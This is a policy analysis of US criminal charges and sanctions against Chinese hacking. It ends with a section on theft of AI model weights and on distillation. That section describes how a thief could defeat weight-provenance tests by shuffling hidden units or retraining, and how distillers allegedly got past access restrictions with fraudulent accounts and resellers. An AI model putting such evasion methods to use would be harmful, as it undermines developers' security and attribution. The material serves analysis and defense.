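Huawei is the usual example of a company that sanctions failed to stop. In *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026), Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says it has "still been able to grow and develop remarkably". Huawei had been shut out of American phone networks for years before the verdict. It has since moved into chipmaking and become an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

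The restrictions did affect Huawei. The United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019 and later cut it off from chips made abroad with American tools. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand under that pressure. But it had the money, engineers and government support to find substitutes over several years. Jinhua, a new company with one product, had less of all three.

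A company's US sales are therefore a poor guide to how much these measures will hurt it. Jinhua had no American customers, but it needed American machines. Companies that need dollar loans or foreign investors are similarly exposed, because banks outside the United States often drop sanctioned clients to protect their own access to dollars. A firm that sells only in China, borrows from state banks and buys Chinese equipment would be the least exposed, and many of the hacking contractors seem to operate roughly this way.

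Zhisuan never became an established business, so it probably has little to lose. The listing matters more to MiraclePlus, which began as the Chinese arm of the American incubator Y Combinator and whose startups may want foreign investors and customers. MiraclePlus's standard 7% stake would not extend a property freeze to those startups, because a freeze covers only companies in which sanctioned owners hold at least half the shares. But founders with plans abroad might now prefer a different backer. Other Chinese investors also have a reason to ask where an engineer's technology came from, which may be the listing's most useful effect if it makes stolen technology harder to finance.

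### Punishment without a trial

The main objection to these measures is that officials can ruin a company on their own finding, without proving anything to a court first.

| | Criminal trial | Entity List | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A jury, or a judge if both sides agree | A committee of officials, by majority vote | The president, or a department acting for the president |
| What they must find | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Reasonable cause to believe that the company endangers US security or foreign policy interests | A link to significant theft, and a significant threat; the Act sets no standard of proof |
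| When the company can respond | Before any penalty | After the listing | After the listing |
| How the company clears itself | Acquittal or appeal | A unanimous vote of the committee | The government lifts the sanctions, or a court orders it to |

Officials may also rely on classified evidence that the company never sees. Federal courts have held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States cannot claim constitutional due process. The companies with the least American business therefore have the least legal protection, although a freeze on American property also does them little harm.

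Defenders of the system say that sanctions are a tool of foreign policy, that nobody has a right to buy American machines or borrow from American banks, and that a government that had to wait for a verdict would usually act too late. The Pangang case supports the last point, since the trial began 14 years after the charges. But acting quickly also risks mistakes, and a company like Jinhua may not survive in its market long enough to benefit from a correction.

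Courts sometimes intervene. In March 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, a label that would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's evidence included an award the Chinese government gave Xiaomi's founder. The Pentagon soon dropped the designation. But Xiaomi could afford to sue, and it won under a law that let a judge examine the evidence. Congress has exempted Entity List decisions from most such review.

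The objection applies much more strongly to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan. A jury convicted Zhisuan's founder of stealing for its benefit. No court has decided what MiraclePlus knew, and Ding got into its programme with a fake reference. The Act does not expressly require those who support a theft to have known about it. If MiraclePlus was deceived, it has to persuade the department that listed it to remove it, or sue.

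## Whether indictments replace, prompt or damage cooperation

Sanctions, fines and arrests in Milan bypass the Chinese authorities. China objects to most of these measures, so they could reduce the help it still gives the United States. An indictment may replace help that China never offered. It may prompt China to help, if China wants to avoid more charges or whatever might follow them. Or it may reduce help that China was already giving. All three could be true, in different years and for different kinds of hacker.

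### The suspended working group

China reacted to the charges against the five officers of Unit 61398 on the day the United States announced them. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the alleged facts "deliberately fabricated" and demanded that Washington withdraw the charges. It also suspended the China-US Cyber Working Group, which the two governments had set up the year before, and promised to "react further". Chinese officials summoned the US ambassador, Max Baucus, according to DW's *China summons US ambassador over cyberspying charges* (2014).

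The working group was a forum for officials to talk. Police did not depend on it to request evidence, and the 2000 agreement on legal assistance stayed in force. *Suspension of cyber group will affect Sino-US talks* (Cao, 2014) reported that Chinese security experts expected some wider harm, because research institutes in the two countries would find it harder to hold conferences while their governments were not speaking. Within days China also announced security checks on imported technology. But Edward Snowden had exposed the scale of American surveillance a year earlier, so China had other reasons for the checks.

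The break in talks on hacking between ministers and diplomats lasted about a year and a half, and no criminal case is publicly known to have failed because of it. China has cut off much more cooperation over other disputes than over any hacking indictment. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended legal assistance in criminal cases along with cooperation against drugs and cross-border crime.

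The i-Soon charges of March 2025 are a good test of whether indictments damage cooperation, because two of the defendants were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which works with the FBI on drugs and fraud. The minister still met the FBI director in Beijing in July 2026, three months after Italy extradited Xu Zewei. Any damage does not seem to have lasted.

### The arrests of September 2015

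Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2015, US officials gave China a list of hackers. A person familiar with the matter recalled the officials saying "Round them up", according to a Washington Post story carried by the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Chinese authorities arrested a handful of people whom Washington had accused of stealing commercial secrets for Chinese state-run companies.

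Nobody outside the two governments knew who the arrested hackers were. Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* considers two possibilities. They might have been soldiers, whom China could say had acted without their commanders' knowledge, or hired hackers, who would make convenient scapegoats for a much larger operation. Either would cause problems for Xi, since the army would resent the arrest of soldiers and contractors would hesitate to work for the state again if hired hackers were arrested.

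The ministerial dialogue that the two presidents had promised began on 1 December 2015. The ministers agreed on what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, and they decided to work together on more cases, including theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). A second round followed in June 2016. By the third round that December, the two governments had opened a hotline and were keeping a joint status report on shared cases, according to the department's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

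The day after the first meeting, Poplin (2015), in *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"*, pointed to a Chinese state news report that Chinese investigators had concluded criminals, not the state, stole background files from the US government's personnel office. SC Magazine reported that China blamed the hackers it had arrested before Xi's visit. A US official said Washington did not know whether those arrested were guilty. American officials had treated the theft as ordinary spying by a rival state. If they were right, China had arrested either the wrong people or its own hackers.

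China could easily have cleared this up by publicizing a name, a date or a trial, as Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, suggested in The Christian Science Monitor's *Experts question China's promise to curb cybercrime*. It does not appear to have done so since. US officials had wanted a public trial, partly because it might deter other hackers. Without one, nobody can tell whether the people arrested spent ten years in prison or went home after a week.

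### Charges or sanctions?

As with Xi's promise that month, the timing suggests that the threat of sanctions did more than the indictment to prompt the arrests. Until then, no known arrest in China had followed the indictment, and The Cipher Brief calls the arrests an "obvious response" to the threat. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that US officials wondered whether China was only trying to avoid sanctions.

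The charges may still have helped. A list of suspects is more worrying when it comes from a government that has already shown it can identify army officers and publish their photographs. Hinck and Maurer cite a claim that Chinese officials took the arrest of Su Bin in Canada, a month after the charges, more seriously than the charges. This is plausible, because Su could talk to investigators. However, the claim comes from a book co-written by John Carlin, whose division was responsible for such cases.

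China had also acted on an American request before any such charges. In December 2010, Chinese authorities detained a man after investigators from NASA, the US space agency, traced intrusions into seven of its systems. Krebs on Security cites this case as evidence that the 2015 arrests were not unprecedented. The authorities held him for breaking administrative law, though, which in China usually means days in detention rather than years. NASA's report to Congress did not mention whether he stood trial.

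### Asking first: the Boyusec case

In September 2017 a grand jury returned a sealed indictment against three men from the contractor Boyusec. On 4 October ministers from both countries met in a renamed version of the dialogue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) records that they intended to answer each other's requests about hacking "in a timely manner". The Justice Department used this channel to ask China to investigate Boyusec and stop its hacking.

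A US request for China's help got "no meaningful response", a spokesperson says in CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*. Prosecutors unsealed the charges in November because they no longer had a law enforcement reason to keep them secret.

This is the clearest example of an indictment replacing cooperation, because prosecutors asked for help and published the indictment only when none came. They had left the Chinese state out of it, so Chinese police could have treated the three as ordinary criminals. Boyusec closed quickly, so publicity achieved part of what the request had not, unless the company's staff carried on elsewhere.

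The contrast with 2015 also supports the view that sanctions mattered more than charges. China made arrests in 2015, when it faced sanctions, but did nothing about Boyusec after the US only asked for help. Two cases can't prove much, especially as Boyusec reportedly worked for the MSS and nobody knows whom the people arrested in 2015 worked for. But China's silence over Boyusec was probably not unusual, since the U.S. Department of Justice later listed better Chinese responses to requests for legal assistance among the goals of its programme against Chinese economic espionage.

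### The same in return

Charging state employees for state work encourages other countries to do the same. In *The Chinese hacking indictments* (2014), Rabkin objected that the United States had made it acceptable to indict soldiers for acts that were lawful in their own country. Rabkin thought the precedent could harm Americans more than China, because the National Security Agency (NSA) had almost certainly wiretapped millions of Chinese citizens and any hostile government could now charge NSA staff and contractors.

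Requests for help can also expose a country's own hacking. In a hypothetical from the Brookings commentary, China asks the United States to investigate ten intrusions. American police could help with eight that were plainly criminal, but they would have to refuse on one that involved human rights communications and one that was a secret American operation against the Chinese military. Refusing to investigate the secret operation would give China a strong hint about who was behind it. A country with many hackers of its own may therefore not want full cooperation, even if the other side offers it.

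Chinese charges would do less harm than American ones because fewer countries would act on them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that Poland could not extradite a man to China because he risked ill-treatment in prison there. The ruling made extradition to China very difficult for all 46 countries under the court. An NSA employee charged by China could therefore still holiday in Italy, though a retired one who wanted to do business in Hong Kong would lose more. Hinck and Maurer report that American government hackers have worried about such charges, since a trial in China would be worse than one in the United States.

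### Whether foreign officials are immune

An officer from Unit 61398 who was brought before a US court might claim immunity. International law gives a few people, such as heads of state and foreign ministers, personal immunity, which protects them from prosecution abroad for anything they do while in office. Military hackers do not hold such posts, so they would have to rely on conduct-based immunity. This covers officials of any rank, even after they leave the job, but only for acts on behalf of their state. Hacking on a commander's orders seems to fit that description, as does most of the NSA's work.

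US law on this is unsettled for several reasons:

- There is no statute to apply. In *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the act governing the immunity of foreign states does not cover individual officials. Judges have to fall back on common law, under which they usually give weight to the US government's opinion.
- In a criminal case, the government giving that opinion is also the prosecutor. Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, lost his claim to immunity in a US drugs case partly because the decision to prosecute him showed that Washington did not consider him immune.
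- States disagree about exceptions. The UN's International Law Commission has drafted a list of crimes that conduct-based immunity should not cover. It includes genocide and torture but not hacking.
- Countries do jail foreign agents who commit crimes on their soil. New Zealand imprisoned two French agents over the 1985 bombing of the ship *Rainbow Warrior*, although France had admitted that they were following orders. It is unclear whether the same reasoning applies to someone who never leaves a desk in Shanghai.

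Goldsmith thought in 2014 that a US court would probably deny the officers immunity, but he described the courts as "all over the place" on immunity. The later conviction of Yanjun Xu shows that someone who works for the MSS can be tried in a US court, though it is weaker evidence about hackers who work only from China.

China could claim conduct-based immunity for indicted hackers only by saying that their hacking was official work, because this immunity belongs to the state. China has always said that its army does not steal trade secrets, so this admission would be awkward. The United States would face much the same problem if China charged an American official, since it rarely confirms its own operations.

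### Wanted in Harbin

China took a long time to name American hackers in an official notice. OODA Loop's *What is our China Cyber Indictment Endgame?* recounts that in 2020 a Chinese company accused the CIA of eleven years of hacking and named one person, and predicted that the Chinese government might move on to indictments. (The person was Joshua Schulte, whom the United States was already prosecuting for leaking the CIA's hacking tools, so the company exposed nobody new.)

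On 15 April 2025, police in the northern city of Harbin said they were looking for three people, Katheryn Wilson, Robert Snelling and Stephen Johnson, whom they accused of working for the NSA and carrying out cyberattacks around the time of the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February. The police offered a reward and also alleged attacks on Chinese companies, including Huawei (Yuan, 2025, *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks*). They accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement as well (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks*).

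The announcement closely copied the American format, with names, an employer and a bounty, but it gave much less evidence than the indictment of Unit 61398. Fortune (2025) reported that the police did not explain how they had got the names or where they thought the three were.

Two months later, police in Guangzhou offered rewards for 20 people they accused of hacking for Taiwan's military. China does not seem to have issued any further notices for named Americans. In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA as an agency, not individual employees, of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time.

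### Detentions after arrests abroad

China has retaliated more harshly when another country has arrested someone. In August 2014, about five weeks after Canadian police arrested Su Bin, Chinese authorities detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a coffee shop near the North Korean border. A lawyer for the family later said Chinese officials had made clear they wanted Canada to block Su's extradition. A Chinese court convicted Kevin Garratt of spying, and China deported him in September 2016, after Su had been sentenced in California. Nine days after Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in December 2018, China detained two more Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It freed them almost three years later, on the day Meng left for home.

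In all these cases China detained citizens of the country that made the arrest, not of the country that requested it. Such retaliation may be the most serious damage these prosecutions can do to cooperation, since the United States needs other countries' police far more than it needs China's. But China does not always retaliate. It protested when Italy arrested and extradited Xu Zewei, but it does not seem to have detained any Italians in response.

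### Would China retaliate anyway?

Defenders of the charges can reply that China accuses the United States of hacking whatever prosecutors do. In 2014 its foreign ministry could already point to Snowden's disclosures. In August 2026 the United States seized the domains of the contractor group QTFY without announcing charges. China still warned Washington against "smearing" it, according to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026), and Feng reports that the foreign ministry brought up the time centre again.

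It is also hard to blame the 2014 charges for the Harbin notice, because the notice came so long afterwards. If China had simply wanted to retaliate in kind, it could have named Americans within weeks. As late as 2020, Hinck and Maurer knew of no adversary that had charged a US official over hacking. They mention that Russia had banned American justice officials from entering the country over the arrest of Roman Seleznev, a hacker whom the United States had not accused of working for the Russian government. So leaving a government out of the charges does not necessarily prevent retaliation.

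This reply accounts well for China's accusations but less well for their form. China might not have put a bounty on named NSA staff if the United States had not spent a decade publishing wanted posters of Chinese officers. The detentions of Canadians are even harder to dismiss because they followed arrests so closely.

### State hackers and private gangs

No government helps a rival prosecute its own people for following orders, and the United States would not hand over NSA staff. Indicting serving Chinese officers therefore doesn't reduce China's cooperation in cases against them, because there was none. The effect is different for other hackers.

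| Who did the hacking | Would Chinese police help? | Cost of a damaged channel for such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Serving officers | No | None |
| Contractors following orders | Very unlikely | Very little |
| Contractors stealing for themselves | Perhaps, if their state customers disown them | A small chance of an arrest in China |
| Private gangs | Sometimes | Lost arrests, evidence and money for victims |

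Chinese police can catch hackers. In August 2015 they announced about 15,000 arrests for online crime, mostly against Chinese victims. In November 2026 their cybersecurity bureau was still publicising a crackdown on hacking, with ten typical cases (Zhao, 2026, *公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪10起典型案例*). The official dialogues have also covered crimes that neither state wants, such as email fraud against businesses, child sexual abuse material and the fentanyl trade.

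So China might respond to charges against a colonel by giving less help against a fentanyl supplier. The record since 2014 suggests that China seldom links the two, perhaps because it also wants American help in finding fraudsters and fugitives. The US government can reduce the risk further by choosing when to unseal an indictment. Hinck and Maurer write that the Justice Department alone decides whether to charge, but may discuss the date of unsealing with the White House and other departments.

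### What only the Chinese authorities can do

A cooperative China could serve six functions, and the United States can partly perform five of them without Chinese help. It already identifies many hackers alone. It can also gather a good deal of evidence from victims and American servers, but it can't search an office in Nanjing or compel the staff to testify. If a hacker travels, police in Italy or Canada can make the arrest and a US court can hold the trial, but only Chinese police and courts can arrest and try hackers who stay in China. Seizing domains may interrupt an operation for a while, but only the Chinese authorities can close the company behind it or order an army unit to stop. Only they can search computers in China for stolen files and delete the copies.

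## What indictments could do about model weight theft from China

As of 5 December 2026, US prosecutors do not appear to have publicly charged anyone with stealing a leading AI developer's model weights. Linwei Ding took files about Google's chips and supercomputers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns servers that three men allegedly diverted to China in breach of export controls.

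The closest case involves OpenAI and has no known link to China. On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. He is charged with intercepting conversations. Prosecutors also accuse him of photographing confidential files and uploading files to Dropbox, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

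The lack of charges is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. A developer might have missed a theft or kept quiet about it, or a court might have sealed an indictment. Google's security researchers wrote in September 2026 that hackers were targeting proprietary AI models and that weights were "high-value targets" (quoted in Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026)).

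### Why weights are a hard case

Stolen model weights work as soon as someone loads them onto enough suitable chips, because the expensive training is already done, whereas someone who steals turbine designs still needs engineers, a factory and several years. The weights can also fit on a portable drive, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte.

A stolen copy of a model's weights performs exactly as well as the original, and the developer still has its own copy, so nothing is visibly missing. A Chinese ministry could run the model in its own data centre, where outsiders could not query it. American intelligence agencies might notice the large number of chips this would require, but from outside they would look much like chips running any other model.

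Criminal cases are also slow compared with AI development. The Pangang trial began 14 years after the charges, while a leading model may have a better successor within months. By the time a court convicts anyone, the stolen model will probably be out of date and have served the thief's purpose. Because models go out of date quickly, stealing one also does less harm, unless the thief has used it to speed up research on the next model.

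### Which crimes it would be

Model weights fit the definition of a trade secret well unless the developer has published them for anyone to download. They are technical information, they are valuable because competitors do not have them, and serious developers restrict access to them. If a developer let thousands of employees download its weights, the defence could argue, as Ding's lawyers did about Google's internal documents, that they were too widely available to be trade secrets.

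Prosecutors would also charge a remote hacker with computer fraud, but that charge is harder to bring against an employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the computer fraud law merely by misusing files they are allowed to open. An engineer whose job includes handling weights might therefore face only the trade secret charges and perhaps wire fraud.

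A full indictment for stealing model weights might resemble *United States of America v. Samaneh Ghandali* (2026), a case over Google trade secrets. That indictment has one count of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, twelve of theft or attempted theft, and one of obstruction. Prosecutors also want the defendants to forfeit property.

The law also covers anyone who receives or possesses a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, which could include a company in China. The maximum fine for a company is $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs the company avoided. For a model that cost $500 million to develop, the fine could in principle reach $1.5 billion. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew about the theft, and a company that bought the weights through a broker would presumably deny knowing.

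### Proving that a model derives from stolen weights

Prosecutors can convict a thief without finding the stolen model in China, because the crime is complete once the thief takes the weights. The developer's access logs and the thief's devices may be enough evidence. The government needs to connect the theft to a particular Chinese model when it wants to accuse or sanction the company using that model.

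The best evidence comes from comparing the two sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. Two models trained from separate random starts should therefore resemble each other no more than chance would predict. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to build a statistical test:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
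2. Shuffle one model's hidden units, which are internal components whose order makes no difference to its answers, and measure again.
3. Repeat many times. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones. If one is a modified copy of the other, the original order should match far better.

With 999 shuffles, there is a one in 1,000 chance that an unrelated pair would match better in its original order than in any shuffled one. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 public models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The researchers also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

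A thief could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units before releasing the model. Another version, also by Zhu and colleagues, first matches up the two models' hidden units, and it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. But it does not give an exact probability, which a defence lawyer would point out to the jury. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that long additional training, or cutting out whole parts of a model, can weaken comparisons based on weights. However, a thief who has to retrain a model extensively loses some of the savings that made the theft attractive.

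The larger problem is getting access to the suspect model's weights. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone could compare those with a stolen original if its owner agreed, but a company that knew it was using stolen weights could keep them private. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) considers suspect models that an investigator can only query through an online service. The owner then needs a recognisable pattern in the answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes training a model to organise its conclusions in secret, statistically detectable ways, and reports that the pattern survives further training, pruning and even distillation, in which another developer trains a new model on the first one's outputs. However, as *AttnDiff* (2026) points out, such a mark cannot protect a version that was stolen before the owner added it.

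A mark that survives distillation can show that a model derives in some way from Claude or GPT, but it is poor evidence that anyone stole the weights. The Chinese company could say that it had only trained on the answers, which may not be a crime. Zhu and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because they classify a distilled model as independent of the original. A match between the weights would therefore be much stronger evidence in court.

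Even a match would not show who took the file or when. Two models may also be related for an innocent reason, such as both developers having started from the same open model. A developer that trained its model from scratch could rule out that explanation with dated copies saved during training.

If the model runs only inside a Chinese government data centre, prosecutors cannot test it. They would have to rely on messages, witnesses or intelligence that they might not be willing to show a court.

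### Five hypothetical thieves

Suppose someone has stolen a complete copy of a leading American model and US investigators know about it. The table covers the six functions of a cooperative police force for each of five possible culprits. It assumes the Chinese authorities would not help, except possibly against the gang.

| Thief | Identify | Obtain evidence | Arrest | Try and punish | Stop the activity | Recover or delete |
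|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSS officer | Can name the officer | Only what is outside China | Almost never | Almost never | No | No |
| Contract hacker who holidays abroad | Can name the hacker, but at the cost of a likely arrest | Also anything the hacker is carrying when arrested | Yes, in some countries | Yes, after extradition | Perhaps, if the employer closes | No |
| Insider in California | Yes | Yes, with search warrants | Yes, before they leave | Yes | Yes, if caught early | Yes, if no copy has left |
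| Chinese AI company | Can name the company | Also its published models, if any | No, apart from staff who travel | Yes, if it appears in court | Perhaps, if the company depends on foreign business | No |
| Criminal gang without state backing | Can name members | Perhaps some from China | Abroad, perhaps in China | Perhaps, in either country | Perhaps | Very doubtful |

An indictment is least effective against the MSS officer, because an officer who directs hackers from Shanghai, unlike Yanjun Xu, has little need to travel. It could still give the public and US allies a more detailed account of who was responsible than a press statement would. But the publicity might help the thief a little by confirming that the stolen file is genuine.

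For the contract hacker, prosecutors would probably want to keep the indictment sealed and wait for a holiday abroad, as they did with Xu Zewei. An arrest months later would not bring the weights back, but the hacker's phone or testimony might reveal who received them, and investigators may have no other way of finding out.

Against an insider, US law enforcement can do almost everything that a cooperative Chinese police force could, including prevent the transfer. Agents can seize the insider's laptop and search their cloud accounts before any copy reaches China. They would need to move quickly, because an employee with access to the weights needs to copy only one file, whereas Ding copied documents for nearly a year before finishing his main set of uploads.

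A company can face trial without any of its staff present, as Huawei did. If it has business abroad, it might plead guilty and promise to delete the weights, but American investigators could not check that it had deleted every copy. Prosecutors could also charge individual executives under seal. The indictment is likely to hurt the company most by giving the government grounds for sanctions.

The gang is the only one of the five that the Chinese police might help catch. But China cooperates against private criminals when it has no use for what they stole, and it would have a use for the weights of a leading American model. Chinese police could arrest the gang, announce the arrests and keep the weights. A gang might also publish the weights if the developer refused to pay a ransom, and arrests in any country would then make little difference.

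### When would the threat work?

By the earlier calculation for hackers, charges should deter a thief if the benefit of the theft (B) is less than the chance of custody times the loss from a prison sentence (p × L), plus other losses such as being unable to travel.

All the dollar values below are assumptions. Suppose a thief would pay $200,000 to avoid a year in prison and expects a ten-year sentence, the maximum for one count of theft of trade secrets. L is then $2 million. The ten-year assumption is generous to the prosecutors. The Washington Times (2026) reported after the verdict that Ding faced up to 70 years on the theft counts and 105 on the espionage counts, but he received one day less than a year.

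| Thief | Benefit (B) | Chance of custody (p) | p × L | Other costs (T + F + N − S) | Total cost | Deterred? | p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSS officer | $100,000 | 0% | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | No | 4% |
| Contract hacker | $500,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | No | 20% |
| Insider | $1 million | 50% | $1 million | $300,000 | $1.3 million | Yes | 35% |
| Gang member | $1 million | 20% | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | No | 40% |

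The contract hacker's 5% is the custody rate for people the United States has publicly charged, so it assumes that investigators identify the thief. The officer's figure is zero because none of the 16 charged officers has reached US custody. The insider's 50% is a guess about how often employers notice in time. The gang member's 20% adds the 5% custody rate to an assumed 15% chance of a similar sentence in China.

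Different assumptions matter for different thieves:

- With the average custody rate of 5%, the officer's total cost would be $120,000 and the table would show deterrence. But the average overstates an officer's risk, and an officer with orders may not have much choice anyway.
- The contract hacker's answer depends on travel. If someone insists on going abroad and half of such travellers get caught, p × L rises to $1 million and the theft is no longer worthwhile. But the hacker can avoid nearly all of this risk by staying in China. The threat of prison therefore can't cost the hacker more than foreign travel is worth to them, however long the sentence.
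- For the insider, the length of the sentence matters a great deal. If judges give about a year, as in Ding's case, the total cost drops to about $400,000 and the theft pays. It also pays if the chance of getting caught is only 20%, even with a ten-year sentence.
- The gang member's answer depends on the Chinese police. They would have to raise the total chance of prison to 40%.

A large enough payment could overturn all of these results. If a state offered an insider $5 million for the weights, even certain arrest would not be a sufficient deterrent on these numbers, because the total cost to the insider would be only $2.3 million. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, since an insider whom the FBI catches before the handover may never get the money. Still, a buyer can raise its price much more easily than Congress can raise the chance of an arrest.

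Nobody can imprison a company, so its calculation is different. Suppose stolen weights save it $500 million and sanctions would cost it $1 billion in foreign business. It should refuse the weights if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 50%. If it sells almost entirely in China and would lose only $100 million, even certain sanctions would not deter it. Its dependence on foreign customers, banks and machinery therefore matters more than the size of any criminal fine.

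### Distillation: an accusation without charges

The United States has already had to respond to Chinese companies that allegedly used distillation to copy abilities from American models without taking the weights. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires continuing access, so the victim can close accounts or change the answers once it notices. Neither measure works against someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without contacting the victim.

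American developers accused Chinese labs of distillation before the government did. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese labs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios thought the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time.

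On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from the models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. The advisory says, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

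China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength and called for more cooperation with the US. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026), which also reported that Beijing had accused American developers in July of training on Chinese models' outputs. The other five companies do not seem to have replied publicly at the time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations, but the US does not appear to have brought criminal charges against the six companies by early December.

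The law probably explains part of the choice. NSA, CISA and FBI describe the conduct largely as a breach of the American companies' terms of use, which is normally a matter for a civil court. A model's answers are not secret from the customer who receives them, and US trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering. A wire fraud charge looks more promising, since the Chinese companies allegedly lied about who they were. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that obtaining a deal by lying can be fraud even if the victim gets paid in full, but courts might not apply this to a chatbot's answers.

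An advisory also needs less proof. Agencies can write "likely", name companies without naming any employee, and rely on intelligence that nobody outside the government will see. The section on DeepSeek, for example, says that the company distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have confused the dates or meant later versions of V3, and the mistake does not show that the accusation is false. If it appeared in an indictment, though, the defence would use it to attack the whole account.

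The agencies also wanted American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they found and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Publishing the methods served that aim better than a grand jury investigation would have. Diplomacy may have played a part too, because Xi Jinping was due at the White House later that month. If talks go well, a government can stop repeating an accusation less conspicuously than it can drop a criminal case. There is no public evidence of how much diplomacy mattered.

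Weight theft would be easier to prosecute than distillation in most of these respects. Breaking into a server and copying a secret file is plainly a crime, and it happens at a particular time and place. If the US government announced such a theft and charged nobody, legal obstacles would explain the lack of charges less convincingly than they do for distillation. Observers might suspect that investigators did not know who had done it, or could not prove it without exposing a source.

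### The best case for charging anyway

Charges could be useful even if they did not deter the Chinese state, because an indictment could present the evidence in a form that allied governments, banks and customers can act on. If the Chinese model has been published, outsiders might be able to check some of that evidence themselves, which was not possible in the Unit 61398 case. Zhu and colleagues' test can compare single components of two models, so a developer might be able to give an outside expert only a few layers of its weights.

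The evidence in an indictment could support sanctions under the 2023 law on stolen trade secrets. Officials can impose sanctions without an indictment, but foreign companies may take them more seriously if prosecutors have published a detailed case. A cloud provider in Singapore that was hosting the model in good faith could no longer say it did not know about the theft. Charges could therefore leave the thief fewer places to sell access to the model, but they would not affect private use in China.

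Charges might affect people in the United States most. Perhaps a few hundred employees at a developer could copy the weights, and most of them have careers, homes and families to lose. All of them would probably take notice of one prosecution that ended in a long sentence. On the assumed numbers, insiders are also the only group that the threat of prison deters.

### The best case for prevention

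Indictments can't recover stolen weights, and they have the least effect on the thieves most able to use those weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for attacks comparable to 1,000 expert staff working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A government that spends that much will not give up just because one of its hackers risks arrest when travelling abroad.

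Their draft standard is for the highest of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It would keep the weights of the most capable models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that have no internet connection and run only approved and signed code. Critical operations would need two people's approval, and staff with unescorted access would go through the strictest vetting and monitoring.

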